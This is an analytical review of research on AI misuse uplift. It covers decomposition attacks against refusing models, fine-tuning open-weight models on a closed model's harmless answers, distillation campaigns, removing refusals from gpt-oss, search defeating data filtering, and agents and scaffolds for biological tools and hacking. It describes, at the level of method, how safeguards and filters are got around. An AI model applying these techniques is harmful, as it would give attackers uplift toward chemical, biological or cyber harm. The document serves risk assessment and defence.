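The multiple-choice format overstates decomposition's lead over jailbreaks, because a refusal counts as a wrong answer, while a real attacker who got one could still guess. If every question that the best jailbreak on GPT-5 missed was a refusal, guessing on those would raise its score to about 39%. Decomposition would then lead by 6 to 12 points instead of 27 to 32. The true lead is between the two ranges, depending on how many of the misses were refusals.

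Some of the uplift also comes from working in steps. The small model scored roughly 28% to 33% when it answered its own sub-questions without a strong model. Compared with that control, GPT-5 added about 20 points rather than 26.

Fifty questions is a small sample. The usual formula for the standard error of a success rate $p$ on $N$ questions is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

which gives 7 points for a score of 50% on 50 questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that error bars based on this formula are usually too narrow when a benchmark has fewer than a few hundred questions. With one of the methods they recommend instead, a score of 50.6% is compatible with a true rate from about 37% to 64%. The improved version of decomposition beat the original by less than three questions, which could easily be luck. The lead over jailbreaks on GPT-5,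 at 13 questions or more, is much harder to explain that way.

Brown and colleagues also used strong models to produce the answer key, treating an answer as correct if the models agreed on it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often choose the same wrong option, and that more accurate models do so more often. If GPT-5 makes the same mistake as the models behind the key, its wrong answer counts as correct. This would inflate the measured uplift, but it should affect the comparison between decomposition and jailbreaks less, because both rely on GPT-5.

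The question format may also give some answers away. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes the biology part of WMDP as gameable, and the paper's stricter version of it leaves out every question that three models could answer from the options alone. The new questions started from WMDP and may have inherited some of these clues, though requiring the small model to fail should have removed the obvious ones.

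Requiring that one model fail every question lowers that model's score, so the uplift on these 50 questions is probably higher than the average over everything GPT-5 refuses. The choice of model matters too. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found that filtering a test with a different model could change how other models ranked on it. Here, the questions were too hard for Qwen2.5-7B, but the larger Qwen model answered two thirds of them.

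### Larger and later tests

Brown and colleagues made a second, easier set of 126 biology questions by using an even smaller model as the filter. Llama 3.1 8B, now the refusing model, scored 40% when asked directly and 84% with decomposition. An uncensored copy of the same Llama model scored higher still, so an attacker who can download the strong model does better by removing its refusals than by working around them.

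*Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* covers a much wider range of harmful aims, 600 in all, from several fields. An uncensored 14B model turned each aim into five harmless-looking questions, one of eight other models answered them, and the 14B model combined the answers. Nearly 90% of the answers contained no refusal. GPT-5.2 refused outright 1.8% of the time and partly refused another 19.2%, but its answers were still among the more useful ones. Partial refusals often seem to leave enough information for the attacker's model to use.

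Within the two model families tested, larger models tended to give more useful answers. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* offers a theoretical reason. Let $R$ be the probability that the combined answers reach a forbidden result, and $R^*$ the same probability for an ideal model that has learned the patterns in its training data perfectly. If the attacker asks $k$ questions, then

$$|R - R^*| \le \sqrt{\frac{k\Delta}{2}}$$

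where $\Delta$ measures how far the model's answers differ from the ideal model's. As models improve, $\Delta$ shrinks and $R$ has to move closer to $R^*$. The bound is too loose to predict much, though. Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, and with five questions the bound reaches 1 once $\Delta$ is 0.4. Because $\Delta$ accumulates over every word of an answer, long answers could easily exceed that.

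The experiment can't give an uplift figure comparable to the one for GPT-5. Four language models judged which of two combined answers would help more, and nobody checked whether either answer was correct. The main comparison was also between the models that answered the questions, rather than between the 14B model with and without their help.

Kothamasu and colleagues avoid both the guessing problem and most of the marking problem. They required their 253 office tasks to be too hard for a weak uncensored model, and about three quarters of their checks on the results are automatic, such as looking for a particular new row in a database. The weak model completed none of the unsplit tasks and the best agent scored 68.3% on the split tasks, which looks like an uplift of 68 points.

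Here too, the figure depends on which weak model is used. Qwen3-Coder-30B, also open-weight, completed 15.7% of the whole tasks and 32.0% of the split ones. For an attacker who already has that model and a way to split the tasks, the best agent adds 36 percentage points. An uncensored version of GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model in the experiment, might reduce the gain further, but Kothamasu and colleagues tested only the ordinary version. GPT-4o split the tasks, so the scores also include planning that a weak model might do worse.

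### Refusals change within weeks

A set of refused questions also goes out of date. Marshall and colleagues retested four closed models in July 2026, weeks after the first run. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on risky prompts had risen by 28 percentage points, while GPT-5.5's had fallen by 15 points and Grok 4.20's by 12. Claude Opus 4.8's rate had not changed. Anyone repeating the experiment by Brown and colleagues would first have to check which of the 50 questions the new target still refuses.

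It may also be harder to get answers to the harmless-looking parts than it was in 2025. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of model and scaffold on 61 research tasks adapted from published biology papers. The combinations refused between 7% and 74% of the tasks, mostly because a provider's filter blocked the request before the model could work on it. Filters this strict would probably stop some decompositions in biology, but they also block professional researchers.

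## Training an open model on a closed model's harmless answers

An attacker who uses decomposition has to return to the closed model for every new task. The attacker can avoid this by collecting harmless answers from the closed model once, fine-tuning an open-weight model on them, and then using only the open-weight model.

Similarly, a forger can ask a calligrapher for a few innocent lines each time she needs them, or she can take a year of calligraphy lessons that don't cover forgery. After the lessons, she can forge letters at home without the teacher seeing them.

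Once the training is over, the closed model's provider receives no more requests to refuse or monitor, and closing the attacker's account does not affect the open model. However, the attacker has to choose a subject in advance and know how to fine-tune a model, whereas the pairs of models in Jones and colleagues' experiments needed no training.

### Three stages and eight tasks

Kaunismaa and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, call this an elicitation attack. It has three stages:

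1. The attacker writes questions in a subject close to the harmful one, none of which asks for dangerous information.
2. A closed model answers them with its safeguards switched on.
3. The attacker fine-tunes an open-weight model on the questions and answers.

The researchers tested this method on eight tasks about chemical weapons that Anthropic had already used to test its filters. They started from uncensored versions of four open-weight models, so any improvement had to come from better answers rather than fewer refusals.

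They also removed training questions about anything a model judged useful for weapons. A real attacker would have no reason to do this, but it means the gain they measured came from harmless material, and a filter better at spotting harmful questions would not have prevented it.

### How much of the gap the training closes

Kaunismaa and colleagues report their results as the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

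$$\text{PGR} = \frac{m(F) - m(W)}{m(S) - m(W)}$$

Here $m$ is a model's score, $W$ is the original open-weight model, $S$ is the strong closed model without its safeguards, and $F$ is the open-weight model after fine-tuning. Suppose the original model scores 30 out of 100, the closed model 80 and the fine-tuned model 50. Fine-tuning has gained 20 of the 50 points between the original model and the closed one, so the PGR is 20/50, or 40%.

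A PGR of 100% means the fine-tuned model has caught up with the closed one. The figure is above 100% if the fine-tuned model overtakes the closed one and below zero if the training makes it worse. A PGR doesn't show how big the gap was. A model that improves from 30 to 32 when the closed model scores 35 also has a PGR of 40%. The PGR doesn't show whether any of the scores is high enough to be dangerous, either.

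In the main result, Llama 3.3 70B had an average PGR of 38.8% across the eight tasks, measured against a jailbroken Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, had a PGR of 24.7%. The gains varied considerably between tasks and were mostly smallest on those that required instructions for making a substance from start to finish.

### Whether the closed model was needed

Fine-tuning might help even if the training answers contain nothing new, because it gives the model practice at writing long technical answers. To test this, Kaunismaa and colleagues repeated the procedure with the open-weight model writing both the questions and the answers. They also fine-tuned the models on free chemistry textbooks, from high-school to undergraduate level, as a stand-in for what the internet already offers. Both produced small gains at best, and sometimes made the models worse.

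The comparison with the model's own answers is convincing because it changes only which model wrote the training data. The textbooks are a poor substitute for the internet. They stop at undergraduate level, and the main comparison used them as plain text, not as answers to questions. An attacker could also let the open-weight model search the web during a task, which the experiment didn't test.

It is less clear what the models learned. On four of the tasks, Kaunismaa and colleagues checked how often Llama 3.3 70B's answers contained a correct overall method. After training, this rose from 0% to 11% on one task, fell from 23% to 0% on another, and barely changed on the other two. With 40 answers per task, 11% is about four. So the training added some facts and removed others. When the researchers supplied the correct method in the prompt, the fine-tuned model generally used it at least as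 well as the original did, which suggests that much of the gain was in working out details.

### Closer subjects, better teachers, more data

The gain depended heavily on how close the training subject was to the harmful one. In a separate comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote harmless answers in several subjects, and Llama 3.3 70B trained on each set in turn. The closest subject gave a PGR of 33.7%, biology gave 16.9% and a less closely related branch of chemistry gave 11.2%. (Each figure has a standard error of about four points, so the order of the last two could be chance.)

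This is also evidence that the open-weight model learned more than how to sound like Claude. Claude's answers in the more distant subjects had much the same length and layout, but training on them helped far less. Kaunismaa and colleagues find this somewhat promising for defenders, because a provider would have to restrict only a narrow field. I am more cautious, because that field includes the ordinary work of many professional chemists.

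Training on openly harmful answers, also written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, worked better still, with a PGR of 50.9%. The harmless answers therefore produced about two thirds of the gain that the harmful ones did, so refusing harmful questions protects only partly against this method.

Using a better closed model more than made up the difference. Within both Anthropic's and OpenAI's model families, harmless answers from each newer release produced a larger gain. Answers from Claude 4 Opus brought Llama 3.3 70B 71.1% of the way to the performance of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was still the baseline for comparison. On one task Llama reached about 180%, well ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet but not necessarily ahead of Claude 4 Opus. More data also helped. Some tasks kept improving up to the largest dataset, while others levelled off at a twentieth of that size.

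Meta released Llama 3.3 70B in December 2024, and Claude 4 Opus came out the following May. A test run when Llama was released could not have measured what Claude 4 Opus would later add to it.

Stricter filters didn't solve the problem either. Kaunismaa and colleagues tested a demonstration version of Claude behind filters that had withstood thousands of hours of attempted jailbreaks. It refused 99.92% of their harmless chemistry questions, which stopped the original procedure completely. But a different set of harmless questions got through, and training on the answers gave a PGR of 49.0%, compared with 47.2% for answers from a similar model without the filters. The two models were asked different questions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the filters, but the filters clearly didn't remove the gain.

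### Grading answers that nobody will try out

All these percentages depend on grading written answers, because the researchers could not have anyone carry out the procedures. In an earlier method, a helpful-only model wrote many good answers to each task, and the grader counted how many of the technical terms common to those answers appeared in a new one. A cake recipe graded this way would get full marks for mentioning flour, eggs and the right temperature, even if its steps were in the wrong order.

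Kaunismaa and colleagues replaced this with a method they call anchored comparison. A strong model compares the answer with fixed reference answers, one part of the task at a time, and checks for wrong details and misordered steps. Scores run from 0 to 8, and a 4 means the answer is as good as the references. The references don't have to be correct, because every model's answers are compared with the same ones.

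To compare the two methods, the researchers had GPT-4.1 plant realistic mistakes in good answers and counted how many lowered the score. They also paid chemistry experts to choose, from each of 120 pairs of answers, the one that would be more useful to a novice. As a check, they included a rule that always picks the longer answer.

| | Keyword grading | Anchored comparison | Longer answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
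| Planted mistakes caught | 10.5% | 50.9% | not tested |
| Agreement with experts' choices | 75% | 88% | 72% |
| Rank correlation with experts' ratings | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.43 |

(The 50.9% in the table has nothing to do with the identical figure for training on harmful answers.)

Keyword grading was barely better than the length rule at predicting which answer the experts would choose, and worse than that rule at predicting how strongly they preferred it. It also gave low scores to published laboratory procedures that specialists had checked. These contained about 40% of the expected keywords, no more than Llama's answers, while Claude's contained 82%. Anchored comparison ranked the published procedures clearly first. Kaunismaa and colleagues caution that the test used research-level questions, on which models do badly, so it probably exaggerates the weakness of keyword grading.

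The main result depends heavily on the grading method: for Llama 3.3 70B, PGR is 61.5% with keyword grading and 38.8% with anchored comparison. The lower figure is more believable, but anchored comparison still missed about half of the planted mistakes. The experts also read answers to only four of the eight tasks, all about making a substance, and mostly the ones where training helped least. The larger gains therefore come mainly from tasks where nobody checked the grader against an expert.

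### What a better answer leaves unknown

An expert may prefer one answer to another and still expect both to fail, because an answer that is better in most respects can be useless if a single detail is wrong. Even with a correct answer, a person must obtain materials and equipment, handle them competently and work out what went wrong when a step fails. The score doesn't account for any of this. Mid-2025 models gave beginners no significant overall improvement in the laboratory trial, which is a good reason not to assume that better text leads to better results.

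Kaunismaa and colleagues worry that if a closed model goes far beyond some dangerous level of ability, an open-weight model that recovers part of the gap between them might cross that level too. They don't claim that their fine-tuned models match the best closed ones. The experiment supports the idea that an open-weight model can recover part of the gap, at least for text, but it can't show where the dangerous level is or whether either model was near it.

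The models are also old. The leading open-weight models of late 2026 are far stronger than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and trail the best closed models by months. This kind of training may have much less to recover, particularly in subjects where the open-weight model is already strong, so the 40% figure is a poor guide to what an attacker could gain today.

### Copying by rival developers

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, and the method above is a narrow form of it. Companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. In 2026, American companies and agencies accused Chinese developers of distilling American models on an enormous scale without permission. The alleged aim was to build better general models, not weapons, but the accusations matter for misuse because the accused companies publish the weights of many of their models.

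Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for 13 million of these and DeepSeek for about 150,000. The main targets were reasoning, coding and tool use. Anthropic later attributed another 28.8 million exchanges to operators linked to Alibaba, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from the American think tank SCSP.

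In September, a joint US advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) went further, naming six companies and describing distillation as the core of their AI development. Some of its details are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, months after R1.

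Later that month, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an attempt to extract its models' protected reasoning, which the models produce before their final answers and OpenAI hides from users. OpenAI linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for this.

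*China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the agencies' claims groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use. The second point is true, as Anthropic and the US agencies acknowledge, but it doesn't answer the charge of using fraudulent accounts. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that some researchers saw no evidence of distillation in Kimi K3 and pointed to the model's technical innovations.

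Providers can count the requests they receive, so somebody probably collected answers on a very large scale. It is harder for outsiders to judge who did it, and harder still to judge how much it improved the resulting models. SCSP points out that nobody has independently verified the counts, and that a narrowing gap between Chinese and American models doesn't prove copying.

### What a copied model can do

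Anthropic argues that copied models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic and OpenAI, gives the same warning. For open-weight models, how much ability the copying transfers matters more than the loss of safeguards. People can remove whatever safeguards the developer trains in, and anyone who downloads the model gets the copied ability without contacting the closed model's provider.

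If the results on related subjects hold more widely, training a model on millions of coding answers would do little to improve its chemistry but could do much more to improve its hacking, which relies heavily on programming. OpenAI's research provides some evidence for this. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that when OpenAI trained models on coding and defensive security work, those given a stronger model's exact reasoning did better than those given summaries of it.

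A White House memo of April 2026 played down the quality of the copies, saying that such models "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Kimi K3 seemed to fit this description in July. It scored close to the leading closed models on popular benchmarks, but The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reported that it was far behind them in mathematics and in a British government test of hacking.

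In *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, Lebovic (2026) challenged the memo a day after it was published. Lebovic tested models on ten hacking scenarios built around real, non-public vulnerabilities, so no model could have memorised the solutions. GLM-5.1, an open-weight model allegedly distilled from Claude Opus 4.6, did better than Opus 4.6 overall. A small Qwen model, which can run on a laptop in compressed form, also beat Opus 4.6 in some scenarios.

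Ten scenarios is a small sample, and Lebovic doesn't present them as a measure of general ability. The newer Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both did better than GLM-5.1. If the allegation is false and Z.ai didn't distil Opus 4.6, the result isn't evidence about copies. But a copy could in principle match or surpass its source, because its developer can train it further or draw on several closed models. The US agencies accuse Z.ai of using both GPT and Claude models.

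OpenAI has responded by protecting its models' reasoning more closely. O'Shei reports that in OpenAI's own tests, attempts to extract that reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. This should make copies less capable, but it would not have stopped Kaunismaa and colleagues, who used only the kind of answers any customer can read.

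## What search, specialist tools and extra training add

An attacker can improve a downloaded model without using a closed one, by training it further, giving it a web browser or connecting it to scientific software. OpenAI tried further training and a browser on its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment, which contributed to the decision to release the model.

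### An attacker with millions to spend

Wallace and colleagues assumed a skilled attacker who can collect specialised training data and spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing. This attacker can't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but can train an existing one much further. To simulate this attacker, the researchers used the software OpenAI uses to train its own reasoning models. It uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and the software adjusts the weights to make successful kinds of attempt more likely.

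Few attackers could match OpenAI at this, so the results probably overstate what most people could do with the same ingredients. But they aren't an upper limit, because the team tried only some of the possible ingredients.

The team rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none. With a little tuning, the model kept its scores on general tests such as graduate-level science questions. The team tested this version by itself and also trained gpt-oss separately for biology and for security.

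### Biology with a browser

For biology, gpt-oss was trained with a web browser. Its training tasks were answering questions from public and in-house collections, finding mistakes in laboratory procedures and doing general research online. The training emphasised finding mistakes because gpt-oss had trailed human experts most at this in early trials. Some of the training material was prepared with help from o3, a stronger closed model from OpenAI, so even this attacker did not rely on gpt-oss alone.

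The training substantially raised scores on many of OpenAI's biology tests. On a test that asked for long written answers about creating biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused every question, while the fine-tuned version beat the experts' score of about 20%. The fine-tuned version still scored below the experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

OpenAI made one of the tests for this study. PhD biologists wrote up procedures they had used that could not be found online, then asked what had gone wrong in a failed experiment. The test comes closer to measuring practical know-how than most written tests do, and gpt-oss beat the other open-weight models on it with or without the extra training.

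The fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four tests and lower on the other three. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies risks from biotechnology, worked with OpenAI on four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well on those as o3, and about 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 (a leading open-weight model at the time) with browsing. Most of OpenAI's questions were harmless stand-ins, so a high score shows relevant knowledge, not the ability to carry out an attack.

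### Security exercises with a terminal

The security training for gpt-oss used 264 capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a deliberately flawed program to find hidden text. The model had a browser and a terminal for running commands.

The training barely helped. On professional-level exercises, the score rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. In five simulated networks, where an attacker usually has to chain several steps together, neither gpt-oss nor o3 succeeded without hints. The model mostly failed because it dropped promising approaches, wasted time on slow commands or guessed an answer too early, mistakes that had little to do with security.

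Real attackers can often try again. Wallace and colleagues estimated the share of exercises that gpt-oss would solve within $k$ attempts as

$$\text{share solved} = 1 - (1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}$$

where $p$ is the success rate of a single attempt. If the attempts were independent, $\alpha$ would be 1. A smaller $\alpha$ allows for a model that keeps making the same mistakes. With $p$ at 20%, ten independent attempts would solve about 89% of the exercises, but with $\alpha$ at 0.5 they would solve only about 51%.

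The fitted curve for gpt-oss reached 75% of the professional exercises after 367 attempts, though this is a rough extrapolation. Someone looking for flaws in public code on their own machine may be able to make hundreds of attempts, but that many attempts on somebody else's live system would probably attract attention.

### What each addition contributed

Wallace and colleagues credit most of the biology gain to the browser and the loss of refusals. They isolated the effect of losing refusals by testing a version with only that change. That change mattered mainly for questions about biological threats, since the model rarely refused the harmless ones. A single training run combined the browsing practice and the biology questions, so the study can't show how much either would have achieved without the other.

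Removing refusals didn't improve performance on the security exercises, because the original gpt-oss never refused them. The browser helped very little. Even after training with it, the model didn't try to browse in 74% of attempts, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%. The researchers had blocked websites that held solutions to prevent cheating. This was necessary for a fair test, but the results may understate how much search helps when someone has already documented a flaw in public.

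In the experiment by Kaunismaa and colleagues, training Llama on a stronger model's work improved its answers on hazardous chemistry. Wallace and colleagues saw no improvement when they fine-tuned gpt-oss on successful attempts by a forerunner of o3. The two results are compatible, since gpt-oss had already had extensive training as an agent, and a model may learn less from a record of commands that worked once than from a good written explanation.

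Using more computation to run the model also added little. In biology, the researchers had many copies of the model answer independently and took the most common answer. This didn't raise scores on either test they tried. Voting can correct errors that vary between attempts, but it can't supply a fact the model lacks. In security, letting the model propose several next steps and pick the best gained at most four points.

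The researchers list several methods they didn't try, including scaffolds that split work among agents and combinations of gpt-oss with other language models. They treated o3 without refusals as a stand-in for the most someone could get from a closed model by jailbreaking or decomposition, but they didn't test it together with gpt-oss.

### What has changed since August 2025

The best open-weight models are now far ahead of gpt-oss. By December 2026 the leader was Kimi K3.1 Pro, which can compete with recent closed models on a general index and on simulated networks, although gpt-oss scored zero on different networks.

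Biology scores have risen too, at least for closed models. In April 2026, SecureBio gave an early version of GPT-5.5 the same four kinds of test it had used for gpt-oss, and the model outscored nearly all of the human experts. The tests had changed since then, so the scores aren't directly comparable, and Kimi's general score doesn't prove that open-weight models have reached GPT-5.5's level in biology. Still, a developer who repeated OpenAI's procedure today would start from a much stronger model, and the browser and extra training might add less.

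### How search brings back filtered knowledge

Search matters most for a model whose developer kept dangerous material out of the training data. With search, the model can read that material and use it to answer many questions it couldn't answer from training alone.

In *Deep Ignorance*, researchers at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford tested the effects and limits of filtering training data. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without text related to biological threats. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents, many of them harmless, without noticeably reducing the models' general knowledge.

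The filtered models resisted retraining through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant scientific text. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps.

Supplying the knowledge in the prompt was much easier. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each based on the summary of a biology paper. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the summary and trivial with it. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the summaries.

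Circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, stopped models from using the summaries. However, fine-tuning quickly undoes it, even when the training data is harmless. When the researchers both fine-tuned the models and gave them the summaries, every defence failed, including filtering combined with circuit breaking.

Every model received exactly the right passage, so this tested reading rather than searching. A real search might return nothing useful, and a model with no knowledge of a subject might not generate useful queries. *Deep Ignorance* also raises the objection, in a footnote, that if the material is easy to find, a person could search for it directly and the model would add little.

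Some evidence goes against this objection. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), beginners with language models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as beginners with only the internet. The models often did even better on their own. So a model can add a lot even for people who can search the internet. But the study didn't look at filtered models, and a model that has to look everything up might help much less.

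OpenAI's own filtering had far less effect than the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*. OpenAI removed some hazardous text from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI hadn't halved. With refusals removed from both, the two models were about equally good at biology. Casper and colleagues suggest that whether filtering works depends on its details, which developers rarely publish. One obvious difference is that halving the material on a subject still leaves a lot to learn from.

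*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, November 2026) makes knowledge harder to train back in by combining filtering with a step that actively pushes the model away from the unwanted subject during its original training. In a test with medicine as the unwanted subject and a one-billion-parameter model, an attacker needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as after filtering alone. This makes fine-tuning much harder, but it doesn't address an attacker who puts the text in the prompt.

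Filtering suits closed models better in this respect, because the provider also controls what the model can look up, while the developer of an open-weight model can't control who connects it to a search engine. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that providers could connect a filtered model to sensitive databases only for trusted users. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) similarly proposes a filtered model for the public and an unfiltered one for trusted users.

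### Tools built for biologists

Researchers have trained some models on proteins and genes instead of text. These models can predict a protein's shape, estimate the effect of changing it or propose a new protein. Scientists use them to develop drugs and vaccines, but they could also help someone design something harmful.

The research organisation RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, have rated AI biological tools by what they can do, how someone might misuse them, how mature they are and how easy they are to get. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) counts 1,107 tools in 76 countries. Of the 57 leading tools the raters examined closely, RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* lists 13 as "Red", meaning high concern. Of the tools classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open source, which would be eight of the 13 if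 both labels cover the same group. The ratings are expert judgements about possible misuse and don't measure what any particular person could do with a tool.

Data filtering seems to protect biological models poorly. Wei et al. (2025) proposed a test of whether filtered biological models withstand fine-tuning, and Casper and colleagues list this work among the cases where filtering fell short. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning reversed filtering at relatively low cost. The researchers kept their models and fine-tuning code private for that reason.

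For most people, a bigger obstacle is that the tools are hard to use. Many have no convenient interface, so the user has to prepare the data, choose the settings and make sense of error messages. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that AI agents could take over much of this work. Tests of what a model knows can't show whether it can do this work, so *ABC-Bench* (2026) and several other recent benchmarks give agents software to use.

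### Agents that choose and run the tools

In June 2026, Lee, Worland and colleagues published *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, a test of the earliest steps in using such tools. They had in mind a user with a life sciences background but no experience with these tools. Three of the seven language models they tested were open-weight models from April.

Many of the models scored around 80% when asked which program performs a given function. Scores fell to between roughly 30% and 70% when the question described a biological goal instead, partly because the closed models refused more often. The models then had to run two tools on practice tasks. Many succeeded in most attempts, and their failures often resulted from a single mistake that an attentive user might have caught.

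The open-weight models did about as well as the closed ones at matching programs to functions and at redesigning a harmless fluorescent protein. Lee and colleagues caution that the tasks were too simple to reveal a gap in design ability. They had installed the tools in advance, had no human comparison group and didn't check in a laboratory whether the proteins worked. They also didn't test switching between more and less permissive models, so the scores may understate what someone could do with several models.

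Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)*, used harder tasks and asked eleven human experts to do three of them without AI. Seven of the 15 models, all closed, refused everything. This table gives average scores from 0 to 1 for the experts, the closed Gemini 3 Pro and three open-weight models:

| | Planning the work | Running a design program | Choosing the best designs |
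|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| Kimi K2, without abandoned runs | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.17 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, without abandoned runs | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.64 |

gpt-oss-120b wrote the most complete plans, well ahead of experts who had an hour for the task, but it couldn't run the program at all. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.2 often stopped before they had done anything. When they carried on, they ran the program at least as well as the experts. The scores imply that this happened in only about five of Kimi's ten runs and three of DeepSeek's, so the evidence is thin, but it suggests that a better scaffold might have helped them a great deal.

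Gemini 3 Pro was the only model to get each of the eight practical steps completely right at least once. Cai and colleagues suggest multiplying a model's success rates on the steps to estimate how often it would complete all of them in a row. For Gemini 3 Pro this gives

$$1.0 \times 1.0 \times 0.3 \times 0.3 \times 1.0 \times 0.5 \times 1.0 \times 0.6 = 0.027$$

or just under 3%. For every other model the result is zero, because each failed at least one step in all ten runs. The models date from 2025, however, and newer ones would probably do better.

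### The same models with and without tools

To find out what the tools themselves add, a tester has to give the same model the same task with and without them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DRYLAB-Bench*, did this with 15 models, including the open-weight Kimi-K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4. The models proposed single changes to proteins in 30 scenarios with potential for misuse. To score the proposals, the researchers looked up measurements that laboratories had already published, so nobody had to make anything. In simplified form, the score for a change $m$ is

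$$z_m = \frac{R(m) - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $R(m)$ is its measured effect, in the direction that would be more harmful, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and the standard deviation for all the changes in the same dataset. A change with an average effect scores 0.

The overall score rose from 0.359 without tools to 0.475 with them, which on a bell curve would be like moving from the 64th percentile to the 68th. The share of proposals in the most harmful tenth rose from 21.4% to 23.5%, compared with the 10% expected from random choice. Most of the advantage over chance therefore came from the language models rather than the tools.

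Even this small gain may not be due entirely to the tools, because the models that used them could also revise their proposals over up to four rounds. Wang and colleagues ran a control with extra rounds but no tools, but its results were too noisy to separate the two effects. Two of the 15 models did very slightly worse with tools. Tools can hurt, for example, when a model relies on one that doesn't measure the property the model is meant to change.

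### From the screen to the laboratory

Producing a working pathogen or toxin takes much more than finding one change to a protein with a promising score. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes the gap between what AI can do on a computer and physical laboratory work as a significant constraint.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the largest public laboratory trial of its kind, found no significant overall benefit for beginners. It tested help from language models, so it can't show what a beginner could achieve with an agent that also runs specialist tools. Cai and colleagues propose an experiment that would fill part of this gap, in which people with different levels of skill would attempt the same design tasks with and without a language model. It would take place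 entirely on computers, so it wouldn't test laboratory work.

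## Cyber agents built around open-weight models

Evidence on what a scaffold adds to an open-weight model is better for hacking than for biology, because testers can build a simulated network and let an AI agent attack it. Every step of breaking into a network happens on computers, so the agent can try each one and often see at once whether it worked. Designing a protein on a computer still leaves work to do in a laboratory.

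### The parts of a scaffold

A scaffold for a capture-the-flag exercise first has the model write a plan to read the program, list the places where it might mishandle unusual input, and test the most likely one. To test an idea, the model writes a command, and the scaffold runs it on an isolated computer and returns the output. The simplest scaffolds do little more than run this loop of tool calls.

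Over hundreds of calls, the record grows longer than the model can use well. A scaffold with a memory keeps notes on what has worked and what has failed, and puts the relevant ones back into the prompt. It may also include a small program that tests the answer when the model reports finding the hidden text. If the answer is wrong, the program sends the model back to its plan with the error message.

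In some scaffolds, a supervising model can also assign a narrow part of the task to a worker, which can be another copy of the same model or a different model. The worker returns only its result, so the supervisor's record doesn't include the worker's failed attempts.

### Why second tries matter so much

Suppose an attack needs ten steps in a row, and a model gets each step right 80% of the time. All ten will work at the first try only about 11% of the time. If the agent can try each step up to $r$ times, its chance of finishing all $n$ steps is

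$$\left(1-(1-p)^r\right)^n$$

where $p$ is the chance that a single try works. With two tries per step the chance of finishing rises from 11% to 66%, and with three it reaches 92%. The model is the same throughout.

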